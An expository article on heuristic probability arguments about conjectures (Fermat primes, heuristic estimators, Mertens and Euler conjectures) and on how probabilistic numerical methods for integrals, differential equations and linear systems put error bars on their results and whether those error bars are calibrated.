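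Finding no primes from $F_5$ to $F_{32}$ agrees with the model, but this is weak evidence because an estimate three times as high would have fit almost as well. The first five numbers fit less well, since the model gives only about a 0.3% chance that all of them would be prime. The model is less reliable for numbers this small, but there is also a reason to expect more primes than it predicts. Édouard Lucas showed that, for $n \ge 2$, every prime factor of $F_n$ leaves remainder 1 on division by $2^{n+2}$, which rules out most small prime factors. For $F_5$, the first two primes that meet this condition are 257 and 641, and 641 divides $F_5$.

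This rules out any factor of $F_{33}$ below about 34 billion. A random number with no factor below $B$ is about $1.78 \ln B$ times as likely to be prime as a typical number of its size. For $F_{33}$, this multiplier is 43. Applying the same correction to $F_{33}$ and every later Fermat number raises the expected number of new primes to about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$.

However, the primes that Lucas's rule allows divide Fermat numbers unusually often. Dubner and Keller (1995) showed in *Factors of generalized Fermat numbers* that a prime $k \cdot 2^n+1$, with $k$ odd, divides $b^{2^m}+1$ for some $m$ for about $1/k$ of all bases $b$. For $641 = 5 \cdot 2^7+1$, that is about one in five bases, whereas 641 divides only one in 641 whole numbers.

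Boklan and Conway (2016), in *Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat Prime!*, argue that the two effects nearly cancel. They put the chance that $F_n$ is prime at no more than about $4/2^n$, so the expected number of new Fermat primes is at most $1/2^{30}$, just under one billionth. They assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis released in November 2026 also establishes a generalisation of it.

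Their argument has a weakness that no such proof can repair. They consider numbers near $F_n$ whose factors all obey Lucas's rule, and calculate what share of these are primes that leave remainder 1 on division by $2^{2n}$, as $F_n$ does. The remainder condition thus restricts the primes but not the numbers they are compared with. If the condition applied to both, the reduction would disappear, and at least half of the remaining numbers would be prime. A chance of at least one half cannot be right for Fermat numbers either, because 28 in a row are composite.

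A new Fermat prime is very unlikely under the simple estimate and both corrected ones, but the estimates range from 3 in 10 billion to 150 in 10 billion, depending on which known facts the calculation uses and how. If every later Fermat number is composite, as we expect, we will never learn from the outcomes which estimate was best.

### From a rule of thumb to an algorithm

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of 105 unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than three quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously because, although a program can check a proof, nobody has an exact standard for when a heuristic argument is valid.

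They propose a similar program for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It takes a precisely defined quantity $Y$ and a list of arguments $\Pi = \{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m\}$, and returns a best guess $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. If $Y$ is 1 when a statement is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is a truth probability. The estimator does not have to find the arguments, only to combine those it receives. Two of the properties that Christiano and colleagues ask for are:

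- linearity: given the same arguments, the estimate of a sum equals the sum of the separate estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by that constant;
- respect for proofs: anyone with a proof that $Y \ge 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of $Y$ from being negative, whatever other arguments are on the list.

An estimator should also return the right value for a constant, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should estimate $XY$ by multiplying its estimates of $X$ and $Y$ unless an argument connects $X$ and $Y$.

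These requirements rule out some natural estimators, such as one that always guesses the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products $AB$, $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$ equals 1 and the others equal 0, so their sum is 1. The estimator guesses ½ for each product, and these guesses add up to 2, so it is not linear. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all the requirements. Their best attempt sometimes produced probabilities below 0 or above 1.

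Fermat's last theorem illustrates how arguments should change a probability estimate. For fourth powers, it states that $a^4+b^4=c^4$ has no solution in positive whole numbers. Take $b \le a$, so that $c^4$ must lie between $a^4$ and $2a^4$. That range contains $a$ numbers of the form $a^4+b^4$ and about $0.19a$ fourth powers. If the two sets are unrelated, the expected number of matches is about $0.19/a^2$. Adding this up over all $a$, with exact counts for small $a$, gives a 2.8% chance of a solution. Christiano and colleagues then revise this figure step by step.

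| Consideration | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| Presumption of independence alone | 2.8% |
| No solution exists with $a = 6$ | 2.3% |
| The smallest solution cannot be a multiple of another | 1.4% |
| Both kinds of number are more common near $a^4$ | 1.7% |
| Fourth powers leave remainder 0 or 1 on division by 5 | 2.2% |

Checking more small cases soon brings the chance below 0.01%, and in fact there is no solution. The last two revisions were valid but moved the estimate away from the truth. Christiano and colleagues accept that this will happen even with an ideal estimator. They add that someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually succeed, so an estimate depends on who chose the arguments as well as whether they are valid.

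### Errors that nobody can predict

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If we knew that the next argument would probably raise our estimate, we should raise it now. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit turns out to be 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and the second is 4, which brings it back to 90. Each digit changes the estimate in a direction nobody could have predicted, and after all twenty the estimate reaches the true value of 78.

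In symbols, for any smaller list of arguments $\Pi'$ taken from $\Pi$,

$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi').$$

A related condition, error orthogonality, requires that the estimator's other guesses not help predict the error in a given guess. If the estimator tended to guess too low for $Y$ whenever its guess for $X$ was high, adding a small multiple of its guess for $X$ would improve its guess for $Y$.

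An estimator could meet the first condition by treating questions about its own output as a special case, even if its other guesses were poor. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider requiring its average error over a specified collection of quantities to be zero. This requirement is weaker than calibration and, like calibration, depends on the reference class. It can still be hard to meet. For the problem of estimating the average product of several related random quantities, they prove that computing an accurate estimator of a simple (linear) kind is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

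### Estimating an average without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, the group behind both papers, now has algorithms that work well on one narrow problem. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output, over random inputs, of a simple kind of neural network with randomly chosen weights. This average is a fixed number for any given network, and researchers usually estimate it by running the network on many inputs and averaging the results.

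Their algorithm approximates the distribution of the values inside the network without running the network on any inputs. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and works forward layer by layer. The simplest version tracks little more than the mean of each value. More accurate versions also track how groups of two, three or four values vary together, using quantities called cumulants, and ignore almost all the higher-order ones. Ignoring those amounts to presuming independence only beyond a chosen level of detail.

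Wu and colleagues prove that, for small error targets and networks of fixed depth, the best version needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks built from polynomial functions. In experiments on a more common type of network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the event became rarer, since sampling needs about a million runs to see a one-in-a-million event once.

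These results show that the presumption of independence can give accurate numbers without anyone having to judge which connections matter. But random weights are a favourable case because they contain no designed or learned structure, and the method does less well on deeper networks. We also can't yet use it to weigh arguments about a conjecture.

### Checking cases is a different kind of evidence

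If a program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, it very probably outputs 1 on most inputs. Christiano and colleagues consider this sampling evidence more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because an overlooked connection cannot invalidate it. But the sample doesn't explain why the program behaves that way. A sample can also mislead if its cases are unrepresentative, and for a conjecture about all whole numbers, we can only check small cases. Fermat relied on such cases when he wrongly generalised from five primes.

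The Mertens conjecture is a more striking example. Each whole number gets a score of 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1. Otherwise, it gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. $M(x)$ is the total score up to $x$. In 1897, Franz Mertens conjectured from a table of the first 10,000 values that $M(x)$ stays between $-\sqrt{x}$ and $\sqrt{x}$ for all $x$ above 1. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985 without finding a specific counterexample. By 2016, Greg Hurst had computed $M(x)$ up to $10^{16}$ and found no violation.

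Heuristic reasoning gave the right answer here. In 1942, Albert Ingham had shown that the conjecture must fail unless the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern the distribution of the primes, satisfy certain exact numerical relations, and nobody knew any reason why they should. A cruder model, which treats the +1 and −1 scores as coin tosses, also predicts that the conjecture fails. But it puts $M(x)$ outside the limits about a fifth of the time, which Hurst's calculations contradict. Violations do exist, but they are so rare that checking $10^{16}$ cases did not find one.

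Euler's conjecture of 1769 that $a^4+b^4+c^4=d^4$ has no solution in positive whole numbers failed in a similar way. The presumption of independence gives infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest is

$$95800^4+217519^4+414560^4=422481^4.$$

The presumption of independence can also fail. For $a^3+b^3=c^3$, the expected number of solutions for each $a$ is about $0.26/a$. These add up to infinity, so the heuristic chance of a solution is 100%. The expected number with $a$ and $b$ up to a million is about three, but there are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The heuristic fails because the possible solutions are not independent. A formula would turn any solution into larger ones, and a careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions,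 there are none at all.

A smaller discrepancy appears when we divide primes by 4. Assuming independence, remainders 1 and 3 should be equally common, but in 1853 Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed that 3 is usually slightly more common. The reason took many decades to find. The even split applies to primes and their powers counted together, and the square of every odd prime leaves remainder 1, so remainder 3 has to be more common among the primes themselves.

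Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the random model itself is wrong about some short intervals. The model implies that intervals of length $(\ln x)^3$ near $x$ contain about $(\ln x)^2$ primes, with a percentage error that shrinks to zero as $x$ grows. Maier showed that there are always some such intervals further out with too many primes by a fixed percentage, and others with too few. The same is true for any exponent larger than 3.

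This happens because the multiples of small primes form a rigid pattern. Of the six numbers after any multiple of 30, only the first is not a multiple of 2, 3 or 5, whereas the average for six consecutive numbers is 1.6. Maier used many more small primes to show that similar imbalances persist in much longer intervals. Researchers had checked the model's predictions for primes over long ranges, where the surpluses and shortages average out. Christiano and colleagues note that mathematicians now usually trust Cramér's model only for such "global" questions, and still decide by informal judgement which questions count as global.

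## How do numerical algorithms put error bars on their results?

Most integrals have no exact formula, so a computer evaluates the function at a few points and estimates the area under the curve from those values. The function's other values are also fixed, but nobody has computed them, so uncertainty about the integral is logical uncertainty. Mathematicians can model the function as random, just as Cramér modelled the primes as a random set whose behaviour he could calculate. Probabilistic numerics is the study of algorithms that express uncertainty about the result by returning a probability distribution instead of a single number.

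*Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (Hennig, Osborne and Girolami, 2015) gives a general recipe for such error bars. The algorithm starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers. It treats the numbers it computes as data and uses them to update the prior to a posterior. It also needs a rule for choosing what to compute next.

The distribution describes what we don't know about the function, just as the 10% probability describes what we don't know about a remote digit of π. People sometimes object that the function is not random, but *Bayesian Probabilistic Numerical Methods* (Cockayne, Oates and colleagues, 2017) argues that statisticians already use probability for quantities that are fixed but unknown.

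### A short history

*A Modern Retrospective on Probabilistic Numerics* (Oates and Sullivan, 2019) traces the idea to Henri Poincaré, who in 1896 wrote an unknown function as a power series with random coefficients and asked for its probable value at a new point. In 1947 John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine thought it best to treat the rounding errors of early computers as random, because the inputs determine these errors completely but in a very complicated way.

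Around 1960 the mathematician Albert Sul'din modelled the function being integrated as a random path and looked for the estimate of the integral with the smallest mean squared error. He found that it was the trapezoid rule, which joins the computed values with straight lines and measures the area underneath. Sul'din's answer was still a single number, but in 1972 Mike Larkin treated the whole posterior distribution as the output. Few of Larkin's colleagues knew what he was working on, and Oates and Sullivan think the computers of the time were too weak to make the idea practical.

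In 1988 the statistician Persi Diaconis asked, "What does it mean to 'know' a function?" His example, which Cockayne and colleagues reproduce, was the integral from 0 to 1 of

$$f(x) = e^{\cosh u}, \qquad \text{where } u = \frac{\cos x + x^2 + x}{\sin(x^3) + 3}.$$

We can tell from the formula that $f$ is smooth, positive and below 20 on this interval, but we can't see at a glance whether it has one peak or several. So we can be unsure how a function behaves even when we have its complete definition.

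Anthony O'Hagan returned to probabilistic integration in 1991, and John Skilling extended the approach to differential equations a year later. Hennig and colleagues combined these separate lines of research in 2015. The field held its first international conference in 2025, and later papers such as *Affine Tracing* (2026), on linear equations, cite the conference proceedings.

### The trapezoid rule as a posterior mean

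Suppose we want the integral of $f$ from 0 to 1 and have computed $f$ at equally spaced points a distance $h$ apart, including both ends. For the prior, we take $f$ to be its starting value plus a Brownian motion, a jagged random path. Over a stretch of length $\ell$, the path changes by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\ell$, where $\sigma$ sets how much the path varies. Changes over separate stretches are independent.

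Now look at a single step, from $a$ to $a+h$, and let $d$ be the rise in $f$ between the two computed values. A point at distance $s$ into the step divides this rise into two parts with variances $\sigma^2 s$ and $\sigma^2(h-s)$. We know that the parts add up to $d$, and the expected share of each is proportional to its variance. The posterior mean at that point is therefore

$$m(a+s) = f(a) + \frac{s}{h}\,d,$$

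which is a straight line between the two computed values. The area under the line is a trapezoid. Adding up all the steps gives the trapezoid rule,

$$\hat I = h\left(\tfrac12 f(0) + f(h) + f(2h) + \cdots + \tfrac12 f(1)\right).$$

The true path can stray from the line between the computed points. Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation*, give the covariance of these departures. At distances $s \le t$ into the same step it is $\sigma^2 s(h-t)/h$. The variance of the area between the path and the line is the integral of this covariance over all pairs of points:

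$$2\int_0^h\!\int_0^t \sigma^2\,\frac{s(h-t)}{h}\,ds\,dt = \sigma^2\int_0^h \frac{t^2(h-t)}{h}\,dt = \frac{\sigma^2h^3}{12}.$$

Once we know the values at the ends of the steps, the departures in different steps are independent, so their variances add. There are $1/h$ steps, which gives

$$\text{posterior variance} = \frac1h\cdot\frac{\sigma^2h^3}{12} = \frac{\sigma^2h^2}{12}.$$

The posterior for the integral is normal with mean $\hat I$ and standard deviation $\sigma h/\sqrt{12}$. This approach is called Bayesian quadrature ("quadrature" is an old word for finding areas).

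The estimate does not depend on $\sigma$, but the error bar is proportional to it. Hennig and colleagues point out that, typically, a family of priors leads to the same classical estimate, and each prior gives it a different error bar. Choosing a sensible error bar means choosing a prior from that family.

### A worked integral

For example, a numerical algorithm can estimate the integral of $e^x$ from 0 to 1 using four steps of width 0.25. The exact answer is $e - 1 \approx 1.7183$. Because $e^x$ is its own antiderivative, the exact area under the curve over each step equals the increase in $e^x$ over that step.

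| Step | Area by trapezoid rule | Exact area, equal to the rise | Rise squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.2855 | 0.2840 | 0.0807 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.3666 | 0.3647 | 0.1330 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.4707 | 0.4683 | 0.2193 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.6044 | 0.6013 | 0.3615 |
| Total | 1.7272 | 1.7183 | 0.7945 |

We still need a value for $\sigma$. A common choice is the value that makes the computed numbers most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate. For $n$ steps, Naslidnyk and colleagues give it as

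$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(\text{rise in step } i)^2}{h}.$$

Here $n \times h = 1$, so $\hat\sigma^2$ is the total of the last column, and $\hat\sigma \approx 0.89$. The standard deviation is then $0.89 \times 0.25/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.064$. The algorithm returns 1.727 ± 0.064, but its actual error is 0.009, so the error bar is about seven times too wide.

One small error is weak evidence of miscalibration, since a perfectly calibrated normal distribution would put the truth this close to its centre about 11% of the time. But the mismatch gets worse as we add steps, and with 64 of them the error bar is 29 times the error. This happens because the prior treats the curve as a Brownian path, which is so jagged that it has no slope at any point, while $e^x$ is smooth. Under the fitted prior, the curve should typically stray from the straight line by about 0.22 in the middle of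 a step. The actual deviation is between 0.009 and 0.019.

A traditional error bound does better here. If the second derivative of $f$ is never larger than $M$ in size, the error of the trapezoid rule on this interval is at most $Mh^2/12$. For $e^x$ we can take $M = e$, which guarantees an error below 0.0142. But the bound requires knowing $M$, which a program that can only compute values of $f$ may be unable to find.

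We can also build the function's smoothness into the prior by using an integrated Brownian motion, whose slope changes continuously. Sullivan (2018) notes that this prior leads to integration with a cubic spline, a smooth chain of cubic curves through the computed values. If we leave the starting height and slope free, the same five values of $e^x$ give an estimate of 1.7196. The error falls to 0.0014 and the standard deviation to about 0.003, only about twice the error.

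Both priors are Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Briol, Oates and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic Integration*, give the posterior for any prior of this kind. Let $k(x,x')$ be the prior covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$, and let the prior mean be zero. Write $\mathbf f$ for the list of computed values, $C$ for the table of covariances $k(x_i,x_j)$ between the computed points, and $z_i$ for the integral of $k(x,x_i)$ over $x$. Then

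$$\text{mean} = z^\top C^{-1}\mathbf f, \qquad \text{variance} = \iint k(x,x')\,dx\,dx' - z^\top C^{-1}z.$$

The first term of the variance is the uncertainty before any computation, and the second is how much the data reduce it. The amount of computation generally grows with the cube of the number of points, though some priors, such as Brownian motion, allow shortcuts.

The error bars are right by construction for functions drawn from the prior. The prior defines the reference class for calibration, here Brownian paths, and $e^x$ is a very untypical one. Tests are needed to show how well such error bars do on real problems.

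### Differential equations

A differential equation specifies the slope of a curve at each point, and the task is to find the curve. For example, $y' = y$ with $y(0) = 1$ has the solution $e^t$. The unknown is now a whole curve, and we cannot look up its height at later times as we could with the integral. But we can compute the slope that the equation requires at any height we try. If the equation is $y' = f(y,t)$, the data are statements that the curve obeys it at chosen times:

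$$y'(t_n) - f(y(t_n), t_n) = 0.$$

*Stable and Scalable Probabilistic Numerical Solvers for Stiff and High-Dimensional ODEs* (Bosch, 2026) describes the standard algorithms for solving ordinary differential equations (ODEs), called ODE filters. Their usual prior is a Brownian motion integrated one or more times. They move forward through time, predicting the next point on the solution curve and then using the equation to correct the prediction.

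The simplest version models the slope as Brownian motion. In the example, the curve starts at height 1 with slope 1, so after a step of 0.25 the predicted height is 1.25. At that height, the equation gives a slope of 1.25. The best guess under the prior is that the slope rose steadily from 1 to 1.25. The average slope is then 1.125, and the corrected height is $1 + 0.25 \times 1.125 = 1.28125$. The true height is 1.2840.

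The height is the integral of the slope, so the error bar comes from the same calculation as before. The height's variance is $\kappa^2h^3/12$, where $\kappa$ measures how much the slope wanders. Fitting $\kappa$ to the single rise of 0.25 gives $\kappa = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 0.018. The actual error is 0.0028, so this error bar is also much too wide. The filter carries both the corrected height and its uncertainty into the next step.

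One step of a standard second-order Runge–Kutta method, from a family of classical methods for differential equations, also gives 1.28125 for this equation. Hennig and colleagues report that suitable priors reproduce several methods in that family exactly.

Unlike with the integral, the data here are slightly wrong, because we computed the slope at the predicted height without knowing the true height. The posterior is therefore only approximate. Better filters allow for the way the required slope changes with height. In the example, this moves the estimate to 1.2838, which is off by 0.0002.

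These better filters are also more stable on stiff problems, where some parts of the solution change much faster than others. Until recently, the work per step grew with the cube of the number of unknown curves. Bosch replaced the slowest calculations with approximations that take work only in proportion to that number, and solved a system of 125,000 equations.

Some researchers avoid putting a prior on the curve. *Bayesian Inference of Discretization Error Means in ODEs via Ensemble Kalman Filtering* (2026) describes methods that add random disturbances to a classical solver. Repeated runs produce different possible curves, and their spread is the error bar.

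### Systems of linear equations

Many large calculations require solving $Ax = b$, where the table of numbers $A$ and the list $b$ are known and the list $x$ is unknown. Exact methods become slow when there are millions of unknowns. Iterative methods instead multiply $A$ by a sequence of chosen lists and use the products to improve an estimate of $x$. A probabilistic linear solver treats these products as data, and its posterior distribution describes how uncertain $x$ remains when the solver stops.

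Two equations are enough to show the idea. Take

$$2x_1 + x_2 = 3, \qquad x_1 + 3x_2 = 4,$$

whose solution is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Let the prior give each unknown an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the solver has used only the first equation, the solution must lie somewhere on the line $2x_1 + x_2 = 3$. The posterior mean is the point on that line nearest the origin, (1.2, 0.6). No uncertainty remains in the direction across the line. Along the line the standard deviation is still 1, and the true solution lies 0.45 away. The second equation removes the remaining uncertainty.

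A solver for a large linear system combines many equations in each matrix-vector product and usually stops long before it has explored every direction. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) describes one such solver, BayesCG, which is based on conjugate gradients. BayesCG assigns zero variance to the directions it has explored but makes no correction for the remaining directions.

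An alternative is to put the prior on the inverse of $A$ and infer the solution from that. *ProbNum* (Wenger, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) presents a software library that supports both approaches. Inferring the inverse is useful when several problems share the same $A$. Hennig and colleagues tested this by deblurring astronomical images, which required solving 40 closely related linear systems. Using the results from previous systems to start each new one cut the initial error by about a factor of ten, and later systems needed fewer steps.

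### What the distribution is for

The posterior can guide the choice of what to compute next. Under the Brownian prior, a step of width $h$ contributes $\sigma^2h^3/12$ to the variance of the integral. Computing the function at the midpoint of a step splits it into two steps of half the width, which together contribute a quarter as much. So for a given $\sigma$, the best next point is the middle of the widest gap. Hennig (2018) notes that an even grid is best if we can plan all the points in advance. Four steps of widths 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give a variance 60% higher than four equal steps.

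This rule doesn't use the function's values. Briol and colleagues explain that, once the prior is fixed, the variance depends only on where we evaluate the function. We can therefore work out the best points once and reuse them for many integrals, but the rule would not place more points near a sudden spike in the function.

With other models, the error bars do depend on the values. Hennig and colleagues tested one on simulated measurements of a star's motion, of the kind astronomers use to count its planets. Comparing different numbers of planets requires integrating over all the unknown features of the orbits, here a 19-dimensional integral. The algorithm used the fact that the function being integrated is always positive, and picked the points that would most reduce the uncertainty in the integral. It reached an accurate answer much sooner than methods based on random sampling, even counting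 the time it spent choosing points.

The same idea has been most successful in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the maximum or minimum of a function that takes a lot of computation to evaluate. Oates and Sullivan report that commercial software already included this method by 2019.

We can also use the error bar to decide when to stop. Suppose we want the integral of $e^x$ to within 0.001, and we keep increasing the number of equal steps until the standard deviation falls below 0.001. With the Brownian prior we would need 65 steps, although 12 are enough to bring the actual error below 0.001. The wide error bar therefore makes us do more than five times the necessary work. An error bar that was too narrow would be more dangerous, because we would stop before the answer was accurate enough.

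Oates and Sullivan argue that probabilistic methods, which return a distribution over the answer, are worthwhile when working out the uncertainty of a rough answer takes less computation than running a good classical method until its error is negligible. Wenger and colleagues give the example of tsunami forecasting, where an accurate simulation can take several hours but people need a forecast much sooner.

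The distribution can also carry information about error into later calculations. *Constrained Gaussian Random Fields with Continuous Linear Boundary Restrictions for Physics-informed Modeling* (2025) warns that ignoring the error of a numerical solution can make scientists' conclusions biased and overconfident. Classical error estimates usually help determine when a single algorithm stops, and the next program in a chain receives only a number. If each program passes on a distribution instead, the final result can reflect all their errors. Cockayne and colleagues give conditions under which the combined output is a valid posterior.

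A chain of this kind can also show where more computing time would help most. Suppose a program adds our integral, with its standard deviation of 0.064, to another computed quantity with an independent standard deviation of 0.010. The standard deviation of the sum is $\sqrt{0.064^2 + 0.010^2} \approx 0.065$. Halving the second quantity's standard deviation would hardly change this, while halving the integral's would reduce it to about 0.034, so the program should use the extra time on the integral. But the integral's actual error is only 0.009, so if the other error bar is accurate, improving either calculation would help about equally.

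## Are the error bars of numerical algorithms right?

The integral of a given function is one fixed number, so a 95% interval either contains it or misses it. We have to choose a reference class to check whether such intervals are right 95% of the time, and an algorithm can pass for one class and fail for another. The class could be functions drawn from the prior, or a set of test problems that resemble real ones. If the algorithm picks its evaluation points at random, the class could also be repeated runs on a single function, each with new points.

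### A definition and a test

Cockayne, Graham and colleagues (2020), in *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated*, give a general definition. Let $\theta$ be the unknown quantity, $\mu_0$ the distribution of problems over which we average, and $y$ the computed data. Write $F_y(t)$ for the probability that the algorithm gives to values up to $t$. The algorithm is strongly calibrated if

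$$\theta \sim \mu_0 \ \text{ and } \ y \text{ computed from } \theta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F_y(\theta) \sim \text{Uniform}(0,1).$$

$F_y(\theta)$ is the probability that the algorithm assigns to values below the true value. It is 0.44 for the earlier integral of $e^x$, where the algorithm returned 1.727 ± 0.064. Over many problems, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time. If the unknown has several parts, the spread must be even for every suitable one-number summary of them.

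To test an algorithm against the definition, we draw many problems from $\mu_0$, run the algorithm on each, and check whether the values of $F_y(\theta)$ look uniform. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the error bars are too narrow, and too many near ½ mean they are too wide.

Bayes' rule passes the test automatically when $\mu_0$ is the algorithm's own prior. An algorithm that returns the prior unchanged also passes, much as a forecaster who always gives the average success rate is calibrated.

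Cockayne and colleagues also define weak calibration, which is easier to test. It requires only that the algorithm's answers, averaged over all the problems, reproduce $\mu_0$. Some very bad algorithms meet this requirement. Suppose that $\theta$ has a standard normal distribution and $y$ is $\theta$ plus standard normal noise. The correct posterior has mean $y/2$ and variance ½. An algorithm that flips the sign of $y$ before computing the posterior is still weakly calibrated, even though its posterior mean usually has the opposite sign to $\theta$.

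### What happens when we fit the scale

The guarantee for Bayes' rule assumes that we know the scale $\sigma$ of the prior, but in practice the algorithm usually fits it to the computed values. Let $C$ be the table of covariances between the $N$ computed points when $\sigma = 1$, and $\mathbf f$ the list of values. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{\mathbf f^\top C^{-1}\mathbf f}{N}.$$

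We get the same number by predicting each value from the ones before it, dividing the squared prediction error by its variance under the prior with $\sigma = 1$, and averaging. With the Brownian prior, the best prediction of each value is the one just before it, so the prediction errors are the changes from step to step. A smooth curve can change a lot while staying close to a straight line between known points, so the fitted error bar is too wide.

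Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, worked out how $\hat\sigma$ behaves for a fixed function as $N$ grows. For a smooth function such as $e^x$ under the Brownian prior, $\hat\sigma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. This makes the standard deviation of the integral shrink like $1/N^{1.5}$, while the error of the trapezoid rule shrinks like $1/N^2$. The ratio of the error bar to the error therefore grows like $\sqrt N$, which is why it rose from 7 at 4 steps to 29 at 64.

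Error bars can become too narrow when the function is rougher than the prior assumes. Let $\alpha$ be the smoothness built into the prior and $\beta$ that of the function, both measured roughly as a number of derivatives. For a function of one variable and $N$ evenly spread points, the ratio of error to error bar can grow like $N^{\alpha-\beta}$ if the scale $\sigma$ stays fixed. Fitting $\sigma$ limits the growth to about $\sqrt N$. If the prior is too smooth by three derivatives, using 100 times as many points could make the ratio a million times larger with a fixed scale, but only about ten times larger with a fitted one.

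These are upper limits. Karvonen and colleagues also tested the integrated Brownian prior on six functions, using up to 256 points. For the two roughest functions, the error bars seemed to become too narrow, but more slowly than the theory allows.

Results about large $N$ do little to guarantee accurate error bars when there are only a few points. For example, $f(x) = \sin^2(4\pi x)$ is zero at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Given only these values, the algorithm fits a scale of zero and returns 0 ± 0, although the integral from 0 to 1 is ½.

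A single scale also can't describe a function that varies more in some places than in others. Cockayne and colleagues simulated functions that were twice as variable at one end of an interval as at the other. If the true scales at the two ends are 1 and 2 and the fitted scale is 1.5, the error bars are 50% too wide at the first end and 25% too narrow at the second.

Cross-validation is another way to fit the scale. It predicts each value from all the others, including those on both sides, which is closer to the task of filling gaps between known points. Naslidnyk and colleagues found that it gives sensible error bars for functions with a wider range of smoothness. For the integral of $e^x$ with the Brownian prior, it makes the error bar about five times too wide at 4 steps and six times at 64, which is still poor but barely gets worse as we add points.

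### Coverage on test integrals

Briol and colleagues measured how often the intervals contain the right answer for two functions of the form

$$f(x) = \exp\bigl(\sin^2(Cx_1) - \lVert x\rVert^2\bigr),$$

with $C = 5$ for an easy version and $C = 20$ for a hard one that oscillates faster. They chose the evaluation points at random and repeated the calculation 500 times in one dimension and 150 times in three. With 500 runs, an observed coverage of 95% has a standard error of about one percentage point.

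The length scale, the distance over which function values stay correlated, was fitted by maximum likelihood. The overall scale was averaged over its possible values, so the answer follows a Student's $t$ distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution. With four points, the 95% interval extends 2.8 standard deviations on either side instead of 2.0.

Given enough points, the intervals were too wide for the easy function and about right for the hard one. With few points, they were too narrow, especially for the hard function. Maximum likelihood gave a long length scale, which corresponds to a smooth function, until there were enough points to reveal the oscillations. The results were generally worse when Briol and colleagues also set the overall scale by maximum likelihood.

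They also tried the method on a computer model of the Teal South oil field, where they needed the average values of nine parameters. A single sample from such a model can take minutes to hours. The usual 95% intervals, based on the random variation between samples, were too narrow for eight of the nine averages, while the Bayesian intervals were too narrow for three. The two methods' estimates were about equally accurate. Nine intervals are too few to establish a coverage rate, but the comparison favours the Bayesian method.

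In a 50-dimensional problem, the intervals mostly covered the true value. But they also gave some probability to negative values, because the prior did not include the fact that the integral had to be positive.

### Differential equations

The usual prior for a differential equation solver is a convenient default that reflects little about the equation, so the guarantee of Bayes' rule doesn't help much. Cockayne and colleagues tested five probabilistic solvers on a predator-prey model. They drew 100 sets of values for its four parameters, started both populations at 10, and compared each solver's distribution for the final populations with the true values.

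Five solvers were each tested for strong calibration on two populations, and nine of the ten tests clearly rejected it. Two of the solvers were ODE filters that differ in how they approximate the equation near the current estimate. One gave error bars that were too narrow, and the other gave error bars that were too wide. The solver that passed one test adds random disturbances to a classical method and sets their size by grid search. Every solver passed the tests of weak calibration, which confirms that weak calibration is easy to satisfy.

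Cockayne and colleagues tested each solver with only one group of settings and warn against drawing general conclusions about any solver. In 2021 Nathanael Bosch, Philipp Hennig and Filip Tronarp compared several ways of fitting the scale in ODE filters, including one that refits it at every step. They found that these methods work well in solvers that adjust their own step size.

### Search directions that depend on the answer

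The posterior of BayesCG, the probabilistic version of the conjugate gradient method, relies on a false assumption regardless of how its scale is chosen. *A Bayesian Conjugate Gradient Method* (2018) derives this posterior by assuming that the search directions, which determine how the solver combines the equations, are given in advance. But BayesCG calculates them from $b$, which depends on the unknown solution $x$ because $b = Ax$.

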